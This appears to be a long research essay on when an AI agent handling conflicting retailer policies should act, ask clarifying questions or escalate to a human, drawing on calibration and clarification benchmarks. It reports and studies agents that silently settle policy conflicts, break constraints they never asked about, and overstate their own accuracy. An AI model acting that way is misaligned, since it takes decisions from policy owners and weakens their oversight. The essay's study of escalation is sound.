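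These methods also compare only accuracy. A system that tracks fatigue will let the agent decide more conflicts as a supervisor tires, which Mou and colleagues warn can reduce human oversight. But the supervisor's fatigue doesn't give the agent any more authority to rank the retailer's policies. For conflicts that the head of operations hasn't delegated to the agent, the retailer should use the comparison only to choose among the people entitled to decide.

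## Whether a model's confidence about what a policy means can be trusted

The calculations so far have taken the agent's 80% confidence about the lamp as given. A real retailer would have to get that number from a language model, then check whether it matched the model's accuracy. Weather forecasters can easily check their forecasts against whether it rained. The retailer would first have to decide what makes a reading of its fraud policy correct.

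### Three standards for a right answer

There are at least three candidates, and each gives the 80% a different meaning.

| Standard | What 80% confidence in paying means | How the retailer could test it |
|---|---|---|
| What the drafters intended | There is an 80% chance that whoever wrote the fraud policy didn't mean it to cover fires. | Compare the agent's readings with drafting notes, or hide a clause and see if the agent can work out what it was. |
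| What most competent readers would say | There is an 80% chance that most informed employees would pay. | Survey employees who haven't seen the agent's answer. |
| What the policy owner would rule | There is an 80% chance that the head of operations would approve the payment. | Collect rulings that the head of operations makes without seeing the agent's answer. |

The standards can conflict. Suppose the fraud policy's author never thought about fires, 70 of the retailer's 100 service employees would pay for the lamp, and the head of operations would refuse. An agent that favors paying is then right if judged by what most employees would do, but wrong if judged by how the head of operations would rule. It is neither right nor wrong if judged by the author's intention, because the author had none about fires.

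When an agent's confidence is checked against a survey of readers, the right level depends on what the agent is predicting. If 70 of those 100 employees would pay, the agent should be certain about the majority view but only 70% confident about the answer of one randomly chosen employee. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, argue that the majority is a poor standard when people inherently disagree, and propose comparing a model's probabilities with the spread of human answers to each question. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) objects to treating that spread as the probability of being correct. If readers make independent, random mistakes, a large majority is much more likely to be right than any one reader, so 70% agreement understates the probability that the majority's answer is correct.

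That objection holds for questions like how many people are in a photo. It is weaker for the lamp, because employees who have all read the same unclear policy may share the same mistake, in which case asking more employees won't correct it.

The escalation threshold depends on the policy owner's ruling, but a survey of employees is still useful as a warning. *Crowd-Calibrator* (2024) describes a model that declines to answer a subjective question when its probabilities are far from the distribution of people's answers. By that rule, the retailer's agent would escalate if it were nearly certain about a case employees disagree about.

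### Four sources of a confidence figure

The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask it for a percentage. But a model that has noticed only one reading of the fraud policy will report its confidence in applying that reading, and the number won't reflect the possibility that the reading is wrong. *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (Nikas, Subramani and Mueller, 2026) describes this risk for ambiguous questions in general.

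Developers can also look at token probabilities. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. If the agent has to answer "pay" or "refuse", its developer may be able to see the probability of each word. This is the probability that the model will write the word, not the probability that the answer is right. In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) put the same insurance questions to several models. GPT-4's probabilities ranged from 0 to 1, while those of a small Mistral model stayed between about 0.2 and 0.6, so a probability of 0.6 from one can't be compared with 0.6 from the other.

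A third method is to ask the same question many times and count the answers. If the agent chooses to pay in 16 runs out of 20, its agreement rate is 80%. This rate measures how stable the model is, so a model with a consistent slant will score 100% on every conflict the slant decides. *Judge AI* (2026) gives a possible example of such a slant. A GPT model decided an appeal that researchers had earlier given to human judges and law students, and its written reasons never mentioned policy considerations, meaning arguments about what a rule is for or what it leads to. Such arguments appeared in 16% of the judges' reasons and 63% of the students'. Written reasons may not reflect what drives a decision, but an agent that did ignore the purpose of the $300 rule could refuse the lamp refund in all 20 runs.

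The last method is to compare answers across different wordings of one question, or across different models. Rewording can show that a model's answer depends on trivial details. Comparing models can reveal one model's quirks, but models trained on similar text may share them.

These methods can give conflicting results for the same question. The legal scholar Jonathan Choi tested models on 2,000 rewordings of each of five legal disputes. *Generative Gap Filling* (Arbel and Hoffman, 2026) calculates from Choi's figures that in one dispute, the verdict flipped in at least 28% of rewordings according to token probabilities, but in at most 3.5% according to the model's stated confidence. The choice of method would therefore have determined whether a company considered the model's verdict stable.

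### What ambiguity does to confidence

*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) tests 16 confidence measures on five models, using 539 factual questions in three versions. One version has a single answer, one has several acceptable answers, and one leaves out so much context that nobody could answer without asking what it means. The researchers scored each measure on how well it ranked answers from most to least reliable, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance. The best score was 0.64 on questions with a single answer and 0.45 when the researchers mixed in the ambiguous versions.

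The models almost never asked for clarification. They picked one meaning and answered as if that meaning were obvious. Most measures showed less uncertainty about these answers than about ordinary wrong ones. Stated percentages were the best measure for two of the models in this test, which suggests that some models can notice ambiguity and report it. A smaller test of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 found the same decline, so the problem isn't limited to older models.

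Trivia questions with missing details are only a rough stand-in for policy conflicts. In the lamp case, the agent can see both policies, which might make the conflict easier to notice than a missing name in a trivia question.

Questions with several acceptable answers caused the opposite error. A model that knows both main factions in the English Civil War may split its answers between them when asked to name one, and the measures then wrongly indicate ignorance. Similarly, if a policy at the retailer let the agent offer either a repair or a replacement, the agent's answers would vary from run to run, but there would be no conflict for a human to resolve.

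*The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reports that confidence measures, even when combined, don't distinguish an ambiguous question from one the model can't answer. Adding a separate classifier to estimate each question's ambiguity made errors easier to predict across all the models and datasets tested.

Nikas and colleagues instead compared models' internal activity on ambiguous sentences and on clear rewrites of the same sentences, then used the differences to guide further training. This greatly improved calibration without making the models less accurate. However, the tests had answer keys, and a company needs access to a model's internals to train it this way. When the researchers strengthened the ambiguity signal, Llama-3.3-70B also began to describe a question about the current Dalai Lama's birth year as slightly ambiguous, because several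 people have held the title. An agent that did this with policies would escalate cases that any employee could settle.

### Tests against court rulings and ordinary readers

Court decisions are the closest match in published research to a policy owner's ruling. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) had a model summarize the facts and each side's best arguments from 500 US appeals on which the judges had split. They then asked three models, 20 times each, which side should win, using settings that made the answers as predictable as possible.

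| Model | Questions on which its answer changed | Answers that matched the court |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 10.6% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 50.4% | 46.4% |

Claude 3.5 was by far the most consistent model, but it matched the court only slightly more than half the time. It gave the same answer all 20 times on 447 questions, and based on the totals, it matched the court on at most 59% of those. Anyone who treated its consistency as confidence would have expected it to match the court on nearly 100% of them.

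The models also agreed with each other on 70% to 79% of answers, much more often than they agreed with the court. Their similar training might explain this, or the summaries may have leaned towards one side.

The test was deliberately hard. The judges had disagreed, the summaries presented both sides as equally strong, and the court had seen a much fuller record than the summaries contained. Informed people also disagree about policy conflicts, so this difficulty makes the results more relevant to escalation. However, the models date from 2024, and newer ones may be steadier and more accurate.

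Purushothama and colleagues measured models against ordinary readers on 138 short insurance disputes. Each dispute depended on the meaning of a word or phrase, such as whether a GPS device is a car "accessory", and about 30 people had judged each one in an earlier study. The researchers asked 15 models about every dispute in nine wordings, some of which just swapped "yes or no" for "no or yes". Only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute produced the same verdict in all nine wordings.

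That number makes the models look worse than they are, because some wordings combined "disagree" with "not" and would confuse people too. But even without the four most troublesome wordings, the verdict was unanimous in only a third of cases. Three models had the opposite fault. When asked in the plainest wording, each gave the same verdict on all 138 disputes. Such a model would have scored as highly reliable on a measure based on repeated runs.

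GPT-4 came closest to human opinion. With the best cutoff for its probabilities, it predicted the majority's verdict in 83% of disputes, whereas always answering "covered" would have been right in 61%. But it was confident in some of its wrong predictions. In one dispute, a sculptor's bathtub cracks and the paint inside leaks through the floor. The policy covers a sudden flow of water from an "internal source". GPT-4 strongly favored coverage, but only 17% of people thought the damage was covered.

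Most of the 15 models were small, and many had little training beyond predicting text. In a follow-up, Petersen and colleagues found that GPT-5 was fairly robust to rewording when it reasoned before answering, but still didn't match human judgments well. If newer models generally follow this pattern, their consistency will improve faster than their accuracy, and inconsistency will be a less useful warning of error.

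### Tests against clauses that the parties wrote

Arbel and Hoffman found much better results using the drafters' standard. They took real contracts, hid a clause the parties had negotiated, and described a dispute that the clause would settle. Readers saw the rest of the contract and chose among four outcomes. The hidden clause recorded what the parties had agreed, so the researchers could grade the answers without relying on a judge or a survey.

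In an invented dispute over one contract, a musician is injured in a fall and cancels a show, and the booking agency still wants its commission. The hidden clause entitles the agency to the commission unless its own gross negligence caused the cancellation. Across three such contracts, laypeople found the right outcome 55% of the time and lawyers 59%, while six language models averaged 88%. The models scored 87% on 119 other contracts, nearly all of which were too recent to have been in the training data of the two models whose cutoff dates are public.

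Models can therefore infer a lot of what drafters meant from the surrounding text, and can do so better than practicing lawyers. This is strong evidence that a model's reading of an incomplete document is more than a guess.

Part of the models' success came from knowing what contracts usually contain. Given only a contract's title, they chose the right outcome 68% of the time in the first three disputes. In the larger set, they were right about 94% of the time when the hidden clause followed the usual legal or commercial default, and 60% when it reversed the default. Another model sorted the clauses into these two groups, so the split is approximate.

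The results also show how often the models were right when they agreed. All six gave the same answer for 89 of the 119 contracts, and that answer was right for 87 of them.

| The six models' answers | Contracts | Share of answers that were right |
|---|---|---|
| All the same | 89 | 98% |
| Split | 30 | 57% |

Unanimity was a good reason to trust the answer here, unlike in the court cases. If unanimous answers were equally reliable for the lamp, acting would cost about $9 on average, slightly less than a $10 review. But 89 contracts are too few to be sure how reliable unanimous answers are. They could plausibly be right only 92% of the time, in which case acting would cost $32 on average.

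The mistakes that every model made were also concentrated in unusual terms. All five contracts that every model got wrong seem to have reversed a standard default. In another dispute, a manufacturer had made extra bottles because of a customer's forecast, and a follow-up question asked what price it could charge for them. All 84 of the models' answers were wrong, and 81 of them were the same. The models picked the price listed prominently at the start of the contract, but the hidden clause set a different one. The fraud policy's $300 limit is similarly prominent.

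### Whether the contract results apply to company policies

Some of the reasons the models succeeded also apply to companies. Policies follow templates, and one section often gives clues about another. If the retailer had lost the page on who pays for return shipping, a model could probably reconstruct it from the rest of the returns policy.

The lamp case is different because no page is missing. A contract records a single bargain, so its clauses tend to fit together. Different people may have written the returns policy and the fraud policy, in different years and with different aims, so there may be no shared intention to recover. Arbel and Hoffman exclude the equivalent situation in contracts, where the parties disagreed about a point and left it open. They think such gaps are rarer than legal scholars assume, but their experiment couldn't measure that, because the parties had agreed on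 every hidden clause.

A contract's meaning is also fixed when the parties sign it, whereas the head of operations can rule against what the fraud policy's author intended. The conflicts that reach an escalation decision are probably more unusual than the average contract clause, because employees and agents settle the ordinary cases without noticing a conflict. The 60% accuracy on unusual terms may therefore predict accuracy on these conflicts better than the 87% average does.

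The method transfers well. The retailer could remove a clause or a recorded ruling from the agent's documents, describe a case that the missing text would settle, and compare the agent's answer with that text. This would take little effort and would help show whether the agent understands the company's habits or only those of retailers in general. However, it would test only questions that someone at the company has already answered.

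### The harm in settling a question silently

All the tests above check whether the model's answer is right. In *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) argue that something can go wrong even when the answer is acceptable. They use "ambiguity collapse" to describe what happens when a model settles on one of a term's several legitimate meanings, bypassing the process by which people would normally debate the meaning and justify a choice.

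An Iowa school district used ChatGPT to find library books depicting "sex acts" after a new state law prohibited such books. The Bible is a borderline case. If the model answers only yes or no, school staff can't see that the case is borderline, so none of them asks what the law should mean for books like it.

If the agent silently paid the refund in the lamp case, the retailer wouldn't learn that its policies conflict. The payment would look like a routine application of the returns policy, even though the agent had chosen between treating customers generously and preventing fraud. If later agents used past refunds as examples, that choice could become the retailer's settled practice without anyone having defended it.

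On this view, agreement between models can be worse than disagreement. Gur-Arieh and colleagues discuss an experiment in which several models applied the principles Anthropic wrote for training its models, and disagreed in 85% of scenarios about what would benefit humanity. If reasonable people also disagree about the question, the usual response of tightening the wording until the models agree would only hide that human disagreement.

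The argument is conceptual and based on examples instead of measurements. It is more persuasive for some terms than others. A society benefits from keeping the meaning of "hate speech" open to debate, but a retailer gains little from unclear refund rules, and its customers would presumably prefer a definite answer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that models often have to pick one meaning to be useful.

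When an agent decides a case itself, the company mainly loses information, but it can avoid this without having every case escalated. An agent that settles a $12 dispute could record both readings of the policy and which one it chose, so that the policy owner can object later. Recording the readings isn't enough if the agent has no authority to choose between them.

### When to escalate and when to act

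Disagreement between runs limits how reliable a single run can be. Suppose the agent chooses to pay for the lamp in 14 runs out of 20 and refuses in 6. If the head of operations would pay, 70% of the runs are right; otherwise, 30% are. Even 70% is far below the lamp's 97.5% threshold. If all 20 runs choose to pay, they are either all right or all wrong, and the count doesn't show which.

This is why low agreement among an agent's runs is better evidence for asking a human than high agreement is for acting. A majority vote of the runs might be right more than 70% of the time, but the retailer would need a record of past votes and rulings to know whether it is.

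Low agreement can still be a false alarm if the answers differ only in their labels, as some did in the test by Borkakoty and colleagues. So the agent should first check whether its answers would lead to different outcomes for the customer, and whether they rely on different clauses. If they do, it should escalate. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a content-moderation system built on this idea. It judges each post under several paraphrases of the same policy. If the verdicts differ, it sends the post to the policy's writers, who can then decide the case and fix the wording.

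To justify acting on a large claim, the agent needs evidence from outside the model. The best evidence is a recorded ruling on the same question or a clause that explicitly settles it. The model's track record also counts if it comes from similar conflicts. Moving the cutoff easily corrects a constant bias like the one DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju analyze, but a model that is overconfident only about unusual terms will pass a test made up of ordinary refunds.

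Agreement alone can be enough when little is at stake, as in a one-off $12 dispute that isn't worth a $10 review.

When every run gives the same answer on a $400 claim, the agent can look for the conflict directly by making the best case for the opposite outcome and quoting the clause that supports it. A fluent argument isn't enough, because a model can argue for almost anything. But in Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's experiment, a legal expert compared contradictory answers from the same model and found no unsound analysis on either side. The agent should escalate if it can make a case for refusing the lamp refund that an informed employee could defend from the text, even if it chose to pay all 20 times.

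## Clarifying questions and when they can settle a conflict

An agent that isn't confident enough to act doesn't always have to escalate. It may only be missing a fact, which it can look up or get by asking the requester a clarifying question. This works only if the agent consults a source that has the missing information.

| What the agent is unsure about | Where the answer can come from | Example from the lamp case |
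|---|---|---|
| A recorded fact | The company's records and documents | What the customer paid for the lamp |
| A fact or wish that the requester knows | The customer | Whether any part of the lamp survived the fire |
| The priority between two policies | The policy owner | Whether the $300 limit covers accidents |

Most of the information an agent lacks probably belongs in the first row. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Clarify the User or Verify the World?*, classified 19,022 steps from τ-bench, the predecessor of *τ²-Bench*. The missing information was about the world, such as the state of a booking, in 89.1% of the steps and about the user in 10.9%. The researchers count policy constraints as facts about the world, so their scheme has no category for a question that the policies leave open.

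An agent can sometimes settle a conflict by looking something up. In the outage task from *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon*, the agent can settle the refund dispute by reading the contract.

### What the customer can settle

Suppose now that the agent in the lamp case has only the customer's word that there was a fire, and thinks there is a 10% chance that the customer made it up. There is still an 80% chance that the head of operations would pay for a lamp that really burned. Paying then has a 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% chance of being right, so it costs 0.28 × $400 = $112 on average.

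The agent could ask for a fire department report first. If every honest customer can produce one and nobody can fake one, the agent will refuse the 10% of claims that are false. It will pay the other 90% at an average cost of $80 each, which brings the average cost across all claims down to $72, a saving of $40.

But a genuine report doesn't settle the policy conflict, so the agent should still escalate, with the report attached.

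The agent could also ask the customer which policy should apply. Nearly every customer with $400 at stake would choose the returns policy, and many would sincerely believe it was the right one. The agent would get that answer whichever reading the head of operations favors, so its confidence would stay at 80% and asking would not help it decide. Asking could even do harm, since a customer who gives an opinion may expect the retailer to follow it.

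Self-interest can affect factual answers too. An agent that asks, "Can you return any part of the lamp, so that I can approve the refund?" has told the customer which answer will get the refund. It would do better to ask what is left of the lamp and request a photo.

Honest people also give poor answers. *Beyond Oracle Communication* (Zhang, Chao and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on simulated users who leave out details, lose patience and change their minds without saying so, sometimes because of a question the agent asked. Better interaction consistently helped the agents, but they still performed far worse than with perfect communication. In *Clarify-Then-Search* (2026), a test of questions asked before a search, 60% to 70% of single questions got the reply "unknown" because the simulated user's intention didn't cover the point.

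An agent can also ask the wrong person. In a conversation from *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), a refund agent had to escalate a case to a supervisor, so it asked the customer for the supervisor's email address. The customer replied that they didn't have a supervisor.

### Ranking questions by what the answer would change

Researchers applied Howard's value of information to clarifying questions before language-model agents existed. Sudha Rao and Hal Daumé III's *Learning to Ask Good Questions* (2018) ranks questions that a reader might ask about a post on StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Their system predicts likely answers to each question, estimates how useful the post would be with each answer added, and averages the results. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) credits this work with the principle that a system should ask when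 the answer would meaningfully change its decision. According to *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026), later systems used similar estimates to write questions as well as rank them.

*AmbigQA* (2020), by Sewon Min and colleagues, is a collection of questions with several right answers, depending on what the asker meant. A system has to find each answer and rewrite the question to fit it. Listing every answer makes sense for an ambiguous trivia question, but the retailer's agent can't both pay for the lamp and refuse to pay.

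Asking more clarifying questions doesn't always help. In *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026), models that followed a clarifying strategy answered 59.8% of AmbigQA questions correctly, compared with 63.5% for models with no special strategy.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer system that decides whether a question is worth asking. A model lists several things the user might want and weights each by how well it fits the conversation. It then simulates the user's answer to a possible question and estimates how much that answer would improve its action. It asks only if the improvement outweighs the burden of asking. On household planning tasks, the system satisfied 56% to 59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to clarify, while asking roughly a fifth as many questions.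 When users could easily correct a mistake, it often acted first and waited for the correction.

The calculation assumes that the user and the agent have the same goal. This is reasonable when people are planning their own chores, but the customer and the retailer are on opposite sides of a $400 dispute. An agent that made this assumption would treat the customer's preference for the returns policy as good evidence of what the retailer wants.

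### Separating doubts about the request from doubts about the action

A single confidence figure can be low because the request is vague, or because the request is clear but the right action isn't. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, separates the two with a prompt. At each step, the model does the following:

1. It reasons about the situation.
2. It rates the uncertainty of the request from 0 (fully specified) to 1 (critical details missing) and explains the rating.
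3. It chooses an action, which must be a request for clarification if the rating is 0.5 or higher.
4. It rates its confidence that the action will help complete the task.

Matsnev tried this with five models on simulated shopping and household tasks, half of which lacked a detail such as a product's color. The F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1, is high only if an agent asks in most of the incomplete tasks and seldom asks in the others. On household tasks, this approach averaged 0.68, compared with 0.39 for agents that gave one confidence figure and 0.50 for agents that also kept a record of their earlier figures. On shopping tasks, the scores were 0.46, 0.18 and 0.21, in the same order.

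Despite the averages, GPT-5.1 did poorly on the shopping tasks. It asked for clarification in only about 10% of the incomplete cases, and nearly three-quarters of its questions came in complete ones. Average task success across all the benchmarks also fell slightly, from 28.6% with the single figure to 27.0%. The drop could be chance, but Matsnev found failed runs in which the model had spent much of its reasoning on whether the request was vague.

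In the lamp case, the request is clear, so the first rating would be close to 0 and the agent wouldn't ask anything. Its doubt would show up in the second rating, but under this method that rating doesn't affect what the agent does, so it could report low confidence and pay anyway.

PROUR, the system that Li, Zhang and colleagues built, responds to both kinds of doubt. It generates five guesses about what the user wants and predicts the agent's next action under each one. It then splits the total uncertainty, measured as entropy, into two parts:

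uncertainty about the next action = disagreement between the guesses + average uncertainty within each guess.

The agent asks the user if the disagreement is high, looks something up if only the second part is high, and acts if both are low. With a small model as the agent, PROUR succeeded on 28.2% of τ-bench tasks, averaged over the retail and airline domains, compared with 17.4% for the same agent without PROUR and 23.6% for the best earlier method. Both sources of information mattered. A version that could only look things up did well on airline tasks (30.0%) but worse than the unaided agent on retail tasks (15.7%).

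For the lamp, all the guesses about the customer's wishes would match, so the disagreement would be 0. If the agent were split 80–20 between paying and refusing, the second part would be about 0.50, above the system's threshold of 0.20. PROUR would treat this as missing information about the world, and the agent would go back to the two policies that caused the split.

### Training a model to ask useful questions

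Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, train the model itself, using a method called CIGAsk. The model practices on questions with known answers while GPT-4o plays a user who knows what each question means. In one example, the question is about a company's operating loss carryforward, but the table has figures for both 2018 and 2019. Before training, the model asked for "more context" and then got the answer wrong. After training, it asked which period the user meant and got the answer right.

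Part of the reward is for the final answer. The model also earns a reward for each question, based on how much the reply helps. A frozen copy of the model estimates the likelihood of the right answer with and without the reply, and the reward is proportional to

log(likelihood with the reply) − log(likelihood without it).

If the reply "2019" raises the likelihood from 20% to 80%, the log-likelihood rises by log 4, or about 1.39, which the method scales down to 0.42. A reply that only repeats the question scores roughly zero. Freezing the copy keeps the standard from shifting as the model learns.

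The model also receives a reward of 0.3 for asking for clarification when the question is ambiguous. It loses 0.3 if it fails to ask about an ambiguous question or asks about a clear one.

On a set of questions about financial tables, the trained model asked for clarification on 87% of the ambiguous questions and 26% of the clear ones. The same model with only ordinary training on examples never asked. CIGAsk raised the answer score from 0.58 to 0.80, where 1 is a perfect match. Without the reward for the decision to ask, the model asked on only 17% of ambiguous questions. Without the reward for helpful replies, it still asked on 76%, but its answers afterward were worse.

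The 26% is a bigger problem than it looks because only about 16% of the questions in the dataset are ambiguous, so roughly three in five of the cases where the model asked for clarification were already clear. A retailer whose policies rarely conflict would have the same problem, and its customers would have to answer the unnecessary questions.

The reward for helpful replies would suit the retailer if it had enough rulings from the head of operations to use as right answers. The agent would get no reward for asking real customers which policy should apply, because they would all give the same reply. But CIGAsk's simulated user knows the hidden intention, so a simulated customer built the same way would know the head of operations' ruling, and the agent would learn to ask customers for it.

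### How often agents ask

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents ask when their instructions are incomplete. It used 48 computer tasks, such as setting permissions on a shared folder, and each task had seven versions. One version gave full instructions. In each of the other six, either the goal, the context (such as which files to use) or the constraints (such as which data the agent may open) were ambiguous or missing. Five models attempted every version three times in each of four harnesses (the software that manages an agent's context and tools), for a total of 20,160 runs.

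Nobody answered the agents' questions, so the researchers estimated how much answers would have helped. For each run in which an agent asked a question, they replaced the result with that agent's average result on the full version. This assumes that the answer would have supplied everything that was missing.

| Problem with the instructions | Runs in which the agent asked | Success rate | Estimated success rate with answers |
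|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous goal | 13.2% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Missing goal | 31.8% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Ambiguous context | 11.7% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Missing context | 15.6% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Ambiguous constraints | 5.8% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Missing constraints | 4.9% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

A run succeeded if the agent finished the task and obeyed every constraint, including any that the instructions left out. With full instructions, 76.5% of runs succeeded.

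Ambiguous constraints are the closest match to a policy conflict, and agents rarely asked about them. One likely reason is that an agent can finish a task without knowing what the rules forbid, but not without knowing the goal. When constraints were ambiguous, agents finished the task in 72.3% of runs but obeyed the constraints in only 46.6%. The estimated gain is small mainly because so few agents asked. When they did, an answer would have turned failure into success about 55% of the time.

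The harness made a large difference, mostly because of NullClaw. Across the six incomplete versions, agents asked clarifying questions in 26.6% of NullClaw runs, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three harnesses. Codex had a higher success rate than NullClaw without answers (22.2% against 19.9%), but NullClaw had the higher estimated rate with answers (36.0% against 29.6%).

The effect also depended on the model. DeepSeek's V4 Pro asked in 47.3% of runs in NullClaw and 3.0% in OpenClaw, while GPT-5.6 Sol asked in 10.5% of runs in NullClaw and 19.4% in OpenClaw. A retailer should therefore test its agent in the software that will run it, because the same model may ask far more or less often in other software.

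### When there is no hidden intention to reveal

These methods and tests assume that the respondent has an intention and can reveal it. In Matsnev's tests, any request for clarification on an incomplete task reveals the whole original goal. *ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) tests coding agents with scripted users whose true intentions are fixed in advance. Zhang and colleagues let a user's intention change, but the user still has only one at a time.

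A conflict between two policies may have no such intention behind it. If the head of operations has never thought about fires, asking whether the $300 limit covers accidents requires them to make a new decision, so the question is an escalation.

An agent needs separate ways to ask and to escalate. *DiscernBench* gives agents no way to ask a question, but the protocol by Shahid and colleagues has both channels. If a customer has two orders and mentions cancelling only one, the agent can ask a short question with set options and then finish the task. If policies conflict or the agent lacks authority, it can decline to decide and say why, and the software escalates the case to an appropriate person.

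### Choosing between looking up, asking and escalating

An agent that notices a possible conflict can work through these steps:

1. List the actions that the policies support, with the clause behind each one.
2. Look up any facts, exceptions and earlier rulings that could eliminate an action. If only one action is left, take it.
3. For each remaining unknown, consider whether any plausible answer would change what happens next. If not, leave it alone.
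4. If the requester has the answer, ask for the fact or wish, and for evidence if the answer is worth money to them. Don't ask them to choose between the policies.
5. If the conflict remains, act only if the policy owner has delegated this kind of choice and confidence is above the escalation threshold, and record both readings. Otherwise, escalate to someone with the authority to decide, and include the facts collected so far.

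For the lamp, the agent finds that the customer paid the full $400 and that no clause or ruling mentions accidents. It asks what is left of the lamp, and the customer sends a photo of ashes. A price of $280 would have settled the conflict at the second step, and a charred base might have settled it at the fourth. Neither was true here, so the agent sends the conflict to the head of operations, who won't need to ask about the price or the remains.

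## How well current models choose between acting and escalating

These steps work only if the agent notices the conflict and can realistically judge how likely it is to be right. Several tests from 2026 measure how well language models choose between acting and asking, though none focuses on contradictions between company policies.

### The thresholds models use by default

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju had eight models predict recorded human decisions, such as whether a lender approved a loan, whether a guest kept a hotel booking, whether readers labeled a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer rated higher. Each case came with a signal, a sentence about how accurate a simple prediction would be, such as a statement that lenders approved 91% of applicants with credit scores above 700. After making each prediction, the model chose whether to implement it or escalate to a person.

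Every model escalated less as the accuracy in the signal rose, but some escalated far more than others. The researchers summarized each model by its implicit threshold, the accuracy at which it escalates half the time. The last column below shows the costs each threshold would suit.

| Model | Implicit threshold | Error cost it suits, as a multiple of review cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
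| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B | Above 100% | None |

A threshold above 100% means that, on the researchers' straight-line fit, the model would escalate more than half the time even if it were certain to be right.

The models hadn't been told any costs at this stage, so none of these thresholds is wrong in itself. But an error about the lamp costs 40 times as much as a review. At 80% confidence, GPT-5-mini would usually pay or refuse without asking, while GPT-5-nano would usually escalate. The larger GPT-5 model was much less cautious than the smaller one, but the larger Qwen model was more cautious, so size doesn't explain the difference. A retailer that upgrades to a bigger model could therefore change how often its agent escalates, even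 if the agent's instructions stay the same.

To estimate the models' confidence, the researchers removed the signal and measured how often each model escalated. If a model escalates 30% of cases without a signal, and also 30% when told that predictions are 85% accurate, they infer that it behaves as if it were 85% accurate. By this measure, models were overconfident in 201 (66%) of 304 combinations of model and case type. The inference is indirect, because a model might escalate for reasons unrelated to accuracy.

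Averages can hide large errors on particular types of cases. Overall, GPT-5-mini behaved as if it were 80% accurate, close to its true accuracy of 78%. But it underestimated its accuracy by 38 percentage points on one type of loan case and overestimated it by 27 on one type of Wikipedia comment. A retailer that checked only its agent's average confidence could miss the same problem with fire claims.

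The models were more cautious about moral dilemmas, such as whom a self-driving car should save. The six models tested on these escalated between 68% and 98% of them, even with a signal. Qwen3.5-9B escalated 68%, although the signals' average accuracy was above its usual threshold. This suggests that some models identify questions of values and treat them differently. But models may not identify a refund dispute as such a question. Agents seldom escalated the ambiguous returns that Borkakoty and colleagues tested.

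### Telling a model what errors cost

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then told two of the models that a wrong answer is four times as bad as escalating, which makes 75% confidence the right threshold for implementing. They also varied whether the models reasoned at length before answering. The table shows how often each model made the right choice between implementing and escalating.

| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
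|---|---|---|
| Neither | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Stating the costs hardly helped Qwen unless it also reasoned. With reasoning alone, Qwen predicted more accurately but escalated less, so its choices were no better overall. GPT-5-mini improved with either change, perhaps because OpenAI doesn't let developers turn its reasoning off completely.

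The researchers got much better results by training Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples. In each example, the model read the accuracy from the signal, calculated the error rate, multiplied it by the penalty for an error and compared the result with the penalty for escalating. The trained model chose correctly in at least 98% of cases on every dataset, including the film ratings, which weren't in its training data.

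When the researchers removed the signal, the trained model's accuracy fell to about 84% on hotel bookings and loans. It still did the arithmetic correctly, but it made up the accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%. The 84% overstates how well the model decides, because an invented figure often leads to the right choice by luck. If an error costs 50 times as much as a review, the threshold for acting is 98%, so any figure in that range leads the model to escalate, which is nearly always right. If an error costs four times as much, the same figures nearly always lead it to act, and the model chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time.

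A policy conflict is like the test without the signal. The retailer can tell its agent that an error costs $400 and a review $10, but no database records the share of fire claims the head of operations would approve. If the retailer made up a figure of 80%, the trained model would escalate the lamp but decide a $40 dispute alone, whatever its real chance of being right. Training can teach a model to apply the threshold, but the retailer still has to supply a trustworthy probability.

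### Noticing what needs an answer

The models in that test had an explicit choice between implementing and escalating, but in ordinary work an agent first has to notice that there is something to ask about. *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 300 tasks, half in software engineering and half in writing database queries. People who knew the subject planted three to five "blockers" in each task. Of the 1,131 blockers, 42% were missing details, 36% were ambiguous requests and 22% were contradictions. In one contradiction, one requirement is to show only the strongest confidence rating for each security flaw, and another is to keep every rating.

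Agents could ask questions through a tool that played a knowledgeable colleague. If a question targeted a blocker, the tool returned the recorded answer. Otherwise it replied "irrelevant question". The researchers scored the questions with a measure called Ask-F1, which combines two shares:

- Precision is the share of the agent's questions that target a blocker.
- Recall is the share of the blockers that the agent asks about.

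Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

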